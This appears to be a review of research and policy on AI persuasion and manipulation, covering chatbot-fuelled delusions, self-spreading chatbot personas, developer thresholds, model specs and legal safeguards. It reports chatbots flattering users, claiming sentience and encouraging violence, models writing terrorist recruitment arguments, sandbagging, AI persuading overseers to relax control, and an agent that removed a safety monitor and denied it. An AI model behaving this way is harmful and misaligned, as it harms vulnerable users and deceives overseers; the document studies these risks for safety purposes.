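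*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' nearly as well as the researchers agreed with each other. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users revealed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

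These figures describe what happened to people who came to harm. The researchers had no comparison group, so they can't show that the chatbots flattered these users more than other users. They also kept only logs that showed evidence of delusions.

Estimates of the prevalence of such cases measure quite different things. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall et al., 2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre. OpenAI used software to look for signs of psychosis or mania among its own users. Its figure comes to about 560,000 people a week, according to the medical case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*.

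| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human Line Project | Cases it has documented | Almost 300 |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose records describe chatbot use that made psychosis worse | 28 of 215,712 (0.013%) |
| OpenAI | Users in a given week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.07% |

Bergson and colleagues' figure is hard to compare with OpenAI's, although they think the two support the same conclusion. Their figure of 28 is probably too low, because a case could appear in the medical records only if a doctor asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. OpenAI's figure includes people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT. If 25 in every 100,000 people developed psychosis each year for other reasons, 800 million users would include 200,000 new cases, and many of those people would presumably tell a chatbot about their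 beliefs.

Machines have featured in delusions for a long time. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 work on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, sometimes through invisible wires attached to the bed. Those machines were imaginary and couldn't have persuaded anyone, but a chatbot answers its users, and the medical records suggest that its answers can make symptoms worse. In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and in only three did it seem to have set off psychosis in someone previously healthy. Twenty-five of the patients had a history of psychiatric medication, but 17 were having their first psychotic episode, so the early stage of an illness may be an especially risky time.

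Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI later admitted was too flattering. But that was more than half of the study period, and many more people were using chatbots by then. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence can't yet establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerability and a chatbot's flattery and mistakes work together. This explanation fits the records better than the idea that a chatbot could do this to anyone.

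### Personas that spread from user to user

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post by Adele Lopez, describes a stranger set of cases, most of which did not involve psychosis. Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found many people who believed they had "awakened" a character in their chatbot. The characters had similar interests, including consciousness, recursion and especially spirals. Their users posted manifestos, campaigned for AI rights, and shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to produce similar characters in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few seeds, and they worked about half the time.

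Such cases were almost unknown before January 2025, and their number rose sharply at the start of April. The rise began several weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update it later withdrew, so Lopez attributes it to an earlier update on 27 March. The strongest predictors seemed to be heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, though the people affected also included successful software developers.

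Lopez calls most of these characters parasitic because they reinforce a user's false beliefs and get the user to spread them. The top commenter objected that people who think they have met a suffering mind are being altruistic, however misguided, and that calling them hosts is like explaining Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez answered that a parasite can harm a willing host, and that the characters also fed users' self-importance. In *Persona Parasitology*, another forum writer asked what the comparison predicts. It might predict that the seeds that spread furthest are those best at getting people to copy them, even when they harm the user.

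The delusions and spirals don't look much like skilled persuasion, which can bring someone to a belief chosen in advance, even against resistance. These chatbots mostly agreed with people and elaborated on what they said, and a small number of users, encouraged by this, took their ideas to extremes. Many people in Lopez's cases recovered, most often after the chatbot told too blatant a lie. The users were also not very useful allies to the chatbots, because moderators quickly removed their posts from ordinary forums. Lopez found the chatbot characters' plans for a new civilisation "very silly".

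They may have had one success after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and their campaign got the model back within days. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o planned anything, and customers sometimes campaign for discontinued drinks too. But OpenAI reversed its decision because users had grown attached to the model, and Lopez points out that future models will learn that this can work.

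### How large the risk is compared with others

Barnes guessed in 2021 that persuasive AI was perhaps a tenth as great a threat as the usual kinds of alignment failure. Linch considers persuasion among the most important AI capabilities to worry about. Some of this disagreement is about what to count. Linch includes takeovers by misaligned AI in which persuasion is a key ability, whereas Barnes's tenth covers only persuasion as a problem distinct from alignment. She thought persuasion across a whole society might also play a significant part in a quarter of alignment failures. If the chance of a catastrophic alignment failure were 10%, then by her estimates persuasion would add one percentage point of risk by itself and play a significant part in 2.5 of the original 10 points.

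The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. Barnes thought that once AI could plan better than people, manipulation would be one of its many tools, and the concern would be the AI's aims. Linch has moved towards this view. He wrote most of his case before METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 on how AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. He now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do all AI research by itself, and he leans towards making a pause in AI development the higher priority.

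An AI that could design its own successors might have quicker ways to gain power than winning over a chief executive or grooming a dictator. That possibility doesn't reduce Dai's worry in the same way, because Dai assumes capable AI that does what people ask. The sooner such AI arrives, the less time people will have to learn how to tell good arguments about their values from merely convincing ones.

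## Safeguards by developers, governments and institutions

A detector protects people only if it flags the manipulation, but other safeguards could work even when nobody notices it. For instance, a developer might withhold a model that is too good at manipulation, and a ministry might arrange its decisions so that one persuaded official can't do much damage. All of these safeguards have a downside, usually the loss of good advice, because an AI that can persuade people to smoke could also help them quit.

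### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests its models for "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current rules, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches that level if it meets four conditions:

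- It can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do.
- It can do so in "identified high stakes contexts".
- The change happens over the course of people's interactions with the model.
- The likely result is severe harm that would not have happened without generative AI.

If early tests suggest a model may be close to the level, Google examines it further and plans safeguards. These might include training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and verifying their identities. Before releasing a model that has reached the level, Google has to make a case that it is safe, and an internal body has to accept the remaining risk.

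Google calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and puts no number on "substantially" or "severe". The models that beat champion debaters moved opinion by about 13 points out of 100, and an outsider can't tell from the definition whether that would count. Google could still release a model that reached the level. In deciding, it may take into account that another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but if they all reason this way, safeguards can fall to the level of the least careful one.

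The level also covers only people who misuse a model. Google addresses misaligned AI separately, by asking whether a model is stealthy enough to get around basic oversight. That criterion doesn't mention persuasion, although an AI that could convince its overseers to trust it would have less need for stealth.

DeepMind runs experiments on people to test how well its models can manipulate them. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to an AI explicitly instructed to manipulate them, some to an AI without such instructions, and some to no AI. The researchers measured participants' attitudes before and after, and then gave them a chance to act, for example by making simulated investments or choosing between dietary supplements.

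DeepMind measures how often a model tries to manipulate ("propensity") separately from how often it succeeds ("efficacy"). Both matter, because a model that tries in 1% of conversations and succeeds in half of those does as much harm as one that tries in half and succeeds in 1% of those. In both cases, 0.5% of conversations end in successful manipulation. Training a model to refuse changes only its propensity, so anyone who undoes the training can use the model's full ability to manipulate.

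The models used manipulative tactics most when the researchers told them to. They were least successful on health, and success on one subject didn't predict success on another. A general rating of "manipulativeness" is therefore doubtful, and a model that passed tests on investments and supplements could still be dangerous on an untested subject. DeepMind is still working out how to test deeply held personal beliefs ethically. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

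A threshold fails if a model can hide its ability. A model that recognised a test could deliberately argue badly, which developers call "sandbagging". Holding back a persuasive model would also prevent beneficial uses. The ability that moved people towards a policy they had opposed is probably much the same one that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by a fifth in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment.

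### Why OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI also used to have a threshold for persuasion. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated models' persuasive ability from low to critical, where "critical" meant that a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said at the time that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk.

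In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. The second version (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The framework is for severe harms that meet certain criteria, including that the harm happens at once or can't be undone, and OpenAI did not think persuasion met these criteria. It also thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

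The blogger Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks that OpenAI was researching. He had considered the coverage of persuasion one of the best features of the original framework, and one that other companies' frameworks lacked. More generally, he thinks that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is doomed to fail.

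The later evidence gives OpenAI some support. Most of the opinion change in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had faded when they measured it again months later, and voters can change their minds back. Google also cites the slow pace of the harm and society's chance to defend itself, though as reasons for moderate security around a manipulative model rather than for dropping the threshold. But the argument applies much better to mass opinion than to a single powerful person, because an official who is persuaded only briefly could still give an AI control of something important in that time.

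OpenAI's replacement safeguards also depend partly on someone noticing misuse. Investigators look into accounts that seem suspicious, and a ban on campaigning stops only customers who obey it or get caught.

### What developers tell their models

Behaviour rules could stop models from manipulating people, if models followed them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should act and why. It allows Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Appeals to emotion are acceptable when they are accurate and relevant, so Claude could tell a mother how much her daughter wants her at the school play. Businesses that build products on Claude may not use it to manipulate their users with false urgency or threats.

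The constitution also says that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or expects that they would be upset to find out. This is a good test for a speaker who knows when it is manipulating someone, but it would do less to restrain a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user and so had no reason to hide it.

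OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI (2025), in the version dated 27 October, promised not to allow anyone to use its models for manipulation that was targeted or on a large scale. It allowed most persuasion on request but forbade targeted political manipulation, and illustrated the difference with examples:

| Request | Intended response |
|---|---|
| A persuasive speech for an election candidate | Write it |
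| Arguments against the user's view that taxes are bad | Give them |
| A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refuse, and offer an untargeted letter |
| Arguments to change the vote of a 41-year-old father of two, who asks for them himself | Give general arguments, not ones tailored to him |

The father loses some useful help, because a model that helped him would also help anyone who pretended to be the person they wanted to manipulate. But experiments have found that tailoring a message adds little to its effect, while filling it with facts adds a lot. This means OpenAI restricted tailoring but allowed the more effective technique. The rule makes more sense as a protection against cruelty, such as playing on a neighbour's insecurities, than as a limit on persuasive power.

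The same version barred a model from steering users towards "an agenda of its own", and counted leaving out relevant facts as steering. A chatbot that decided on its own to mention only the favourable studies of a supplement would break this rule, but one doing so for the seller might not, because the agenda would be the seller's. OpenAI gave businesses wide freedom to have a model argue for one side, and acknowledged that users might not know. Even the rule against lying was a default that a business could override with explicit instructions, although OpenAI's usage policies separately prohibit some deception. The rules therefore protected users least when a business had a commercial motive to mislead them.

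Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the version of 29 October 2026 similar in outlook to an earlier one, with the basic prohibitions unchanged. OpenAI now organises the document around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and they shouldn't infer such a request from what they think a user wants to hear.

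One new passage addresses a problem that Tarsney's definition of manipulation also raises. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users would respond if they had more information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their actual decision. This guards against a model that manipulates people towards what it predicts they would want on reflection. The model still chooses which considerations to bring up, however, and Wei Dai's worry that AI could corrupt people's values while trying to help starts with such choices.

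OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the document. A week before publishing the new version, it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Whether models refuse to persuade people of harmful things

Written rules are weak evidence of what a model will do when asked to recruit for a terrorist group. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested this by telling leading models to persuade a user of one of 600 statements. The statements ranged from harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, through conspiracy theories to incitement to kidnap people for ransom. Another model played the user, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade.

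Kowal and colleagues measured attempts at persuasion rather than whether they succeeded. This let them test arguments for joining a terrorist group without exposing real people to them or relying on a simulated user's change of mind. They also argue that an attempt that fails on one person may work on someone more vulnerable, and that for the worst crimes even a very low success rate would do serious harm.

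Many of the models simply complied:

- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sympathetic and coercive arguments for joining the terrorist group ISIS.
- GPT-4o-mini tried to convince a user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench.
- Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still made an attempt in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics.
- GPT-4o refused on 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful topics, depending on the kind of harm. After the researchers retrained it on harmful examples, it almost never refused.

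Refusals seem fairly easy to improve once a developer looks for the problem. After the researchers told Google, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 agreed to argue for the extreme topics fell by more than 50 percentage points in a later version. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The retrained GPT-4o points to a more lasting weakness, since anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. Small, freely available models can also be made about as persuasive as the largest ones, so a determined recruiter doesn't need a commercial chatbot.

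The test also covers only cases where someone asks a model to persuade. A model might refuse every such request and still flatter its users into bad decisions, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did. Stricter refusals could also block a historian or teacher who has good reason to ask for the best case for a terrible idea.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids selling or using AI systems that manipulate people, but only when all of the ban's conditions are met.

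In the earlier example, a seller's chatbot truthfully describes five favourable studies of a memory supplement and never mentions the five unfavourable ones. A man with a failing memory who believes the chatbot might spend €40 a month on the supplement and put off seeing a doctor for a year, while a treatable illness gets worse.

| Element | What the law requires | The man and the supplement |
|---|---|---|
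| Technique | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably present if the seller chose the studies to mislead, though every statement is true |
| Distorted decision | The technique aims at, or results in, a serious loss of the ability to make an informed decision, and the person decides differently because of it | Likely, but hard to prove, since he might have bought the supplement anyway |
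| Significant harm | The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | The year without treatment would probably count, but the €40 a month probably wouldn't |

On the first element, the European Commission's guidelines describe deceptive techniques as giving false or misleading information, which could include true statements that mislead. The law doesn't require the technique to be hidden, since the Act's preamble includes techniques that people are aware of but can't resist, perhaps such as an open guilt trip. The seller doesn't have to intend harm either. The guidelines also discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques in training because the feedback can be gamed, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

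The second element is the hardest to prove for one person, because nobody can observe what that person would have done after hearing about all ten studies. A regulator with access to the seller's records could compare sales by two versions of the chatbot, one of which mentioned every study. That would show how many people the omission had influenced, but not whether that person was one of them.

The third element excludes most buyers. A thousand healthy people who each wasted €40 have probably not suffered significant harm, although the same chatbot misled them in the same way. Older European consumer law covers some of these cases, because it prohibits sellers from leaving out important information even if the buyer suffers no serious harm. But it protects people only as customers, so it wouldn't help someone whose chatbot had turned them against a friend.

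The Act can deter manipulation that regulators rarely detect, but only weakly. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. If regulators had a 1% chance of detecting the manipulation, the expected fine would be at most €700,000, and manipulation that earned more than that would still be profitable. A stricter definition of manipulation could catch more cases. Under the preamble, however, ordinary lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation, and if the law left sellers unsure what was allowed, they might remove useful advice from their chatbots.

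### A duty to assess the risk

The EU also has rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can use its code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory has to assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Its description of manipulation, which is close to the worry discussed on LessWrong, covers strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and singles out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

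OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. In Europe, OpenAI therefore has to assess a risk that its own framework no longer tracks. A duty to assess risk suits undetectable manipulation better than a ban does, because the developer has to look for a dangerous ability before anyone is harmed. Its main weakness is that developers largely decide how much risk is acceptable. They also choose most of the tests, and there is no established way to measure influence over a prime minister.

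### American and Chinese rules for companion chatbots

American states have concentrated on chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York also requires these chatbots to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't human. California requires such a notice if a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. For users the company knows are children, California also requires a reminder every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break.

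These laws would do little about the influence Barnes imagined, in which a companion gradually leads someone to adopt its controller's opinions. Most people who talk to a companion know that it is an AI. Neither law prohibits the companion from making users feel guilty about saying goodbye, a tactic that researchers found in five of six popular apps. An early draft of California's law would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards, which can make an app compulsive, as they do slot machines, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the law.

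China's internet regulator went much further in its draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft forbids companies from designing services to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them addicted. It also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions. It requires companies to let users leave easily, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and watch for signs of dependence.

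Rules about a product's design can work without anyone judging individual conversations, because an inspector can check whether a company rewards its chatbot for keeping people online. But a company that monitors its users for dependence also learns who is most dependent, which a manipulator would want to know. The Chinese rules protect people from companies but not from the state, which requires AI services to follow its political line. They would do nothing to stop governments from combining propaganda with censorship, which Kokotajlo fears.

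These rules could also make AI companions less helpful to the people who benefit from them. A lonely person may not want a reminder every few hours that their friend is a machine, and a company that fears lawsuits may end a conversation when the user most needs to talk.

### Labels

Labels are the cheapest safeguard and the easiest to write into law. The best evidence that they don't weaken persuasion comes from an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people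 changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

Labels should matter more when a message depends on who is speaking, as the invented survivor's comments on Reddit did, but they don't disclose the speaker's aims. Warnings that an AI may be selective, or that it has instructions to push a particular position, are more informative, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports that they help. But a developer has to know an AI's aim to disclose it on a label, and the developer of a misaligned model wouldn't know it.

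Labels on AI-written text do little harm if they have no effect. But a label that worked by making people distrust everything an AI wrote would also make them distrust its accurate medical advice.

### Limits on speed, length and memory

Better evidence supports a cap on how fast and how much an AI can write. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, such a cap reduced the AI's persuasiveness to the level of coached debaters. A regulator could check compliance by timing the AI's replies and counting the words, without having to define manipulation.

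The cap also made the AI less useful. People who talked to the slowed version said they had learned much less. Much of what people want from AI, such as a draft contract or a full explanation of a diagnosis, is long, and they don't want to wait for it. Lawmakers could apply the cap only to political conversations, but a program would have to identify which conversations are political. An AI companion could also influence someone's politics by talking about their neighbours.

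An AI limited to short replies could still talk to millions of people at once and make up for the limit with more conversations. The limit might therefore prevent a rushed decision after one overwhelming chat, but it would do little to prevent influence over months.

Limits on memory and personal data are aimed at manipulation that builds over many conversations. An AI that forgets each conversation can't use what it learned last week about someone's fears or wait for a good moment to return to a subject. Developers would also have fewer long records for training a more persuasive model. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisers to get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online, but these rules don't cover a chatbot's ordinary answers.

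The experimental evidence for such limits is weak so far, since tailoring added so little. But the experiments were mostly single conversations with strangers, and nobody has compared an AI companion that remembers what a user confided over a year with one that doesn't.

AI assistants would be less useful if they forgot their users after each conversation. A patient would have to explain their allergies and past treatments every time, and the assistant couldn't notice a symptom getting worse over several months. Developers are moving towards greater use of memory. OpenAI's new Model Spec has a section on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America. A compromise that would preserve more of the benefit is to let an assistant keep its memory but put important questions to a second AI that has none. The second AI's advice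 would be less personal, but it couldn't draw on past conversations to influence the person.

### Delays

The safeguards that require the least understanding of AI are those that institutions already use against human persuaders. Europeans who buy something online can generally cancel within 14 days. A government could similarly require a week between an AI's recommendation and any decision that would be hard to reverse.

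A week's delay before an official acts would help someone like SoundLogic, who released the AI in one of Tuxedage's games and later thought better of it. But a week may not be long enough, since conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. The delay is probably more valuable for giving other people time to object and check facts, though it does nothing if the official spends the week talking to the same AI.

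Delay can also be harmful when the AI is right. If it has found a fault in a dam, waiting a week could be disastrous. But allowing exceptions for emergencies would give a manipulative AI an incentive to invent them.

### Decisions that need several people

Armed forces have long required two people to act together before anyone can launch a nuclear weapon. The same principle would make it harder for an AI to get its way by winning over one person, but a lot depends on the voting rule. Suppose that an AI argues for a harmful proposal and has the same chance of persuading each member of a committee, independent of the others. Suppose also that each member would approve a good proposal 90% of the time:

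| Who has to agree | Harmful proposal passes if the AI persuades each person 30% of the time | Harmful proposal passes if it persuades each person 70% of the time | Good proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| A majority of five | 16% | 84% | 99% |
| All five | 0.2% | 17% | 59% |

A majority vote helps against a persuader who usually fails, but against one who usually succeeds it is worse than leaving the decision to one person, because the few members who resist can be outvoted. Requiring everyone to agree helps in both cases, but it also blocks more than four in ten good proposals. Unanimity therefore suits decisions where doing nothing is safe, such as whether to give an AI control of its own computers, but is poorly suited to a hospital's daily work.

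The figures also depend on the members deciding independently. If all five read the same AI's summary, or if the first two to be convinced then convince the rest, the committee may be little safer than one person. Members could use AI systems from different companies, though these may share blind spots. One or two members could work only from original documents and human advice, which would make their judgement more independent but also slower and sometimes less well informed.

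### Refusing to engage

In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, the gatekeepers could have won by typing "no" for two hours. However persuasive an AI is, it can't directly change someone's mind about a subject they never discuss with it. Refusing to talk is the only safeguard here that doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable, but it protects only the person who refuses, and the AI can still reach them through a friend or colleague who listened to it.

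Refusing to hear arguments from AI as a general policy would mean giving up most of what AI is good for. In one hypothetical case, a politician ignored her AI's doubts about an infrastructure bill and suffered serious consequences. People who refuse to hear arguments also keep their existing mistakes.

A company could adopt a narrower rule and relax the controls on an AI only on the basis of evidence from tests the AI didn't run, never because of a conversation with it, however convincing. Staff could still take the AI's advice about everything else, so they would give up less of its help. They would sometimes keep a harmless AI under tight control for longer than necessary, and the rule would hold only if they had written it before the AI had a chance to argue about what it should cover.
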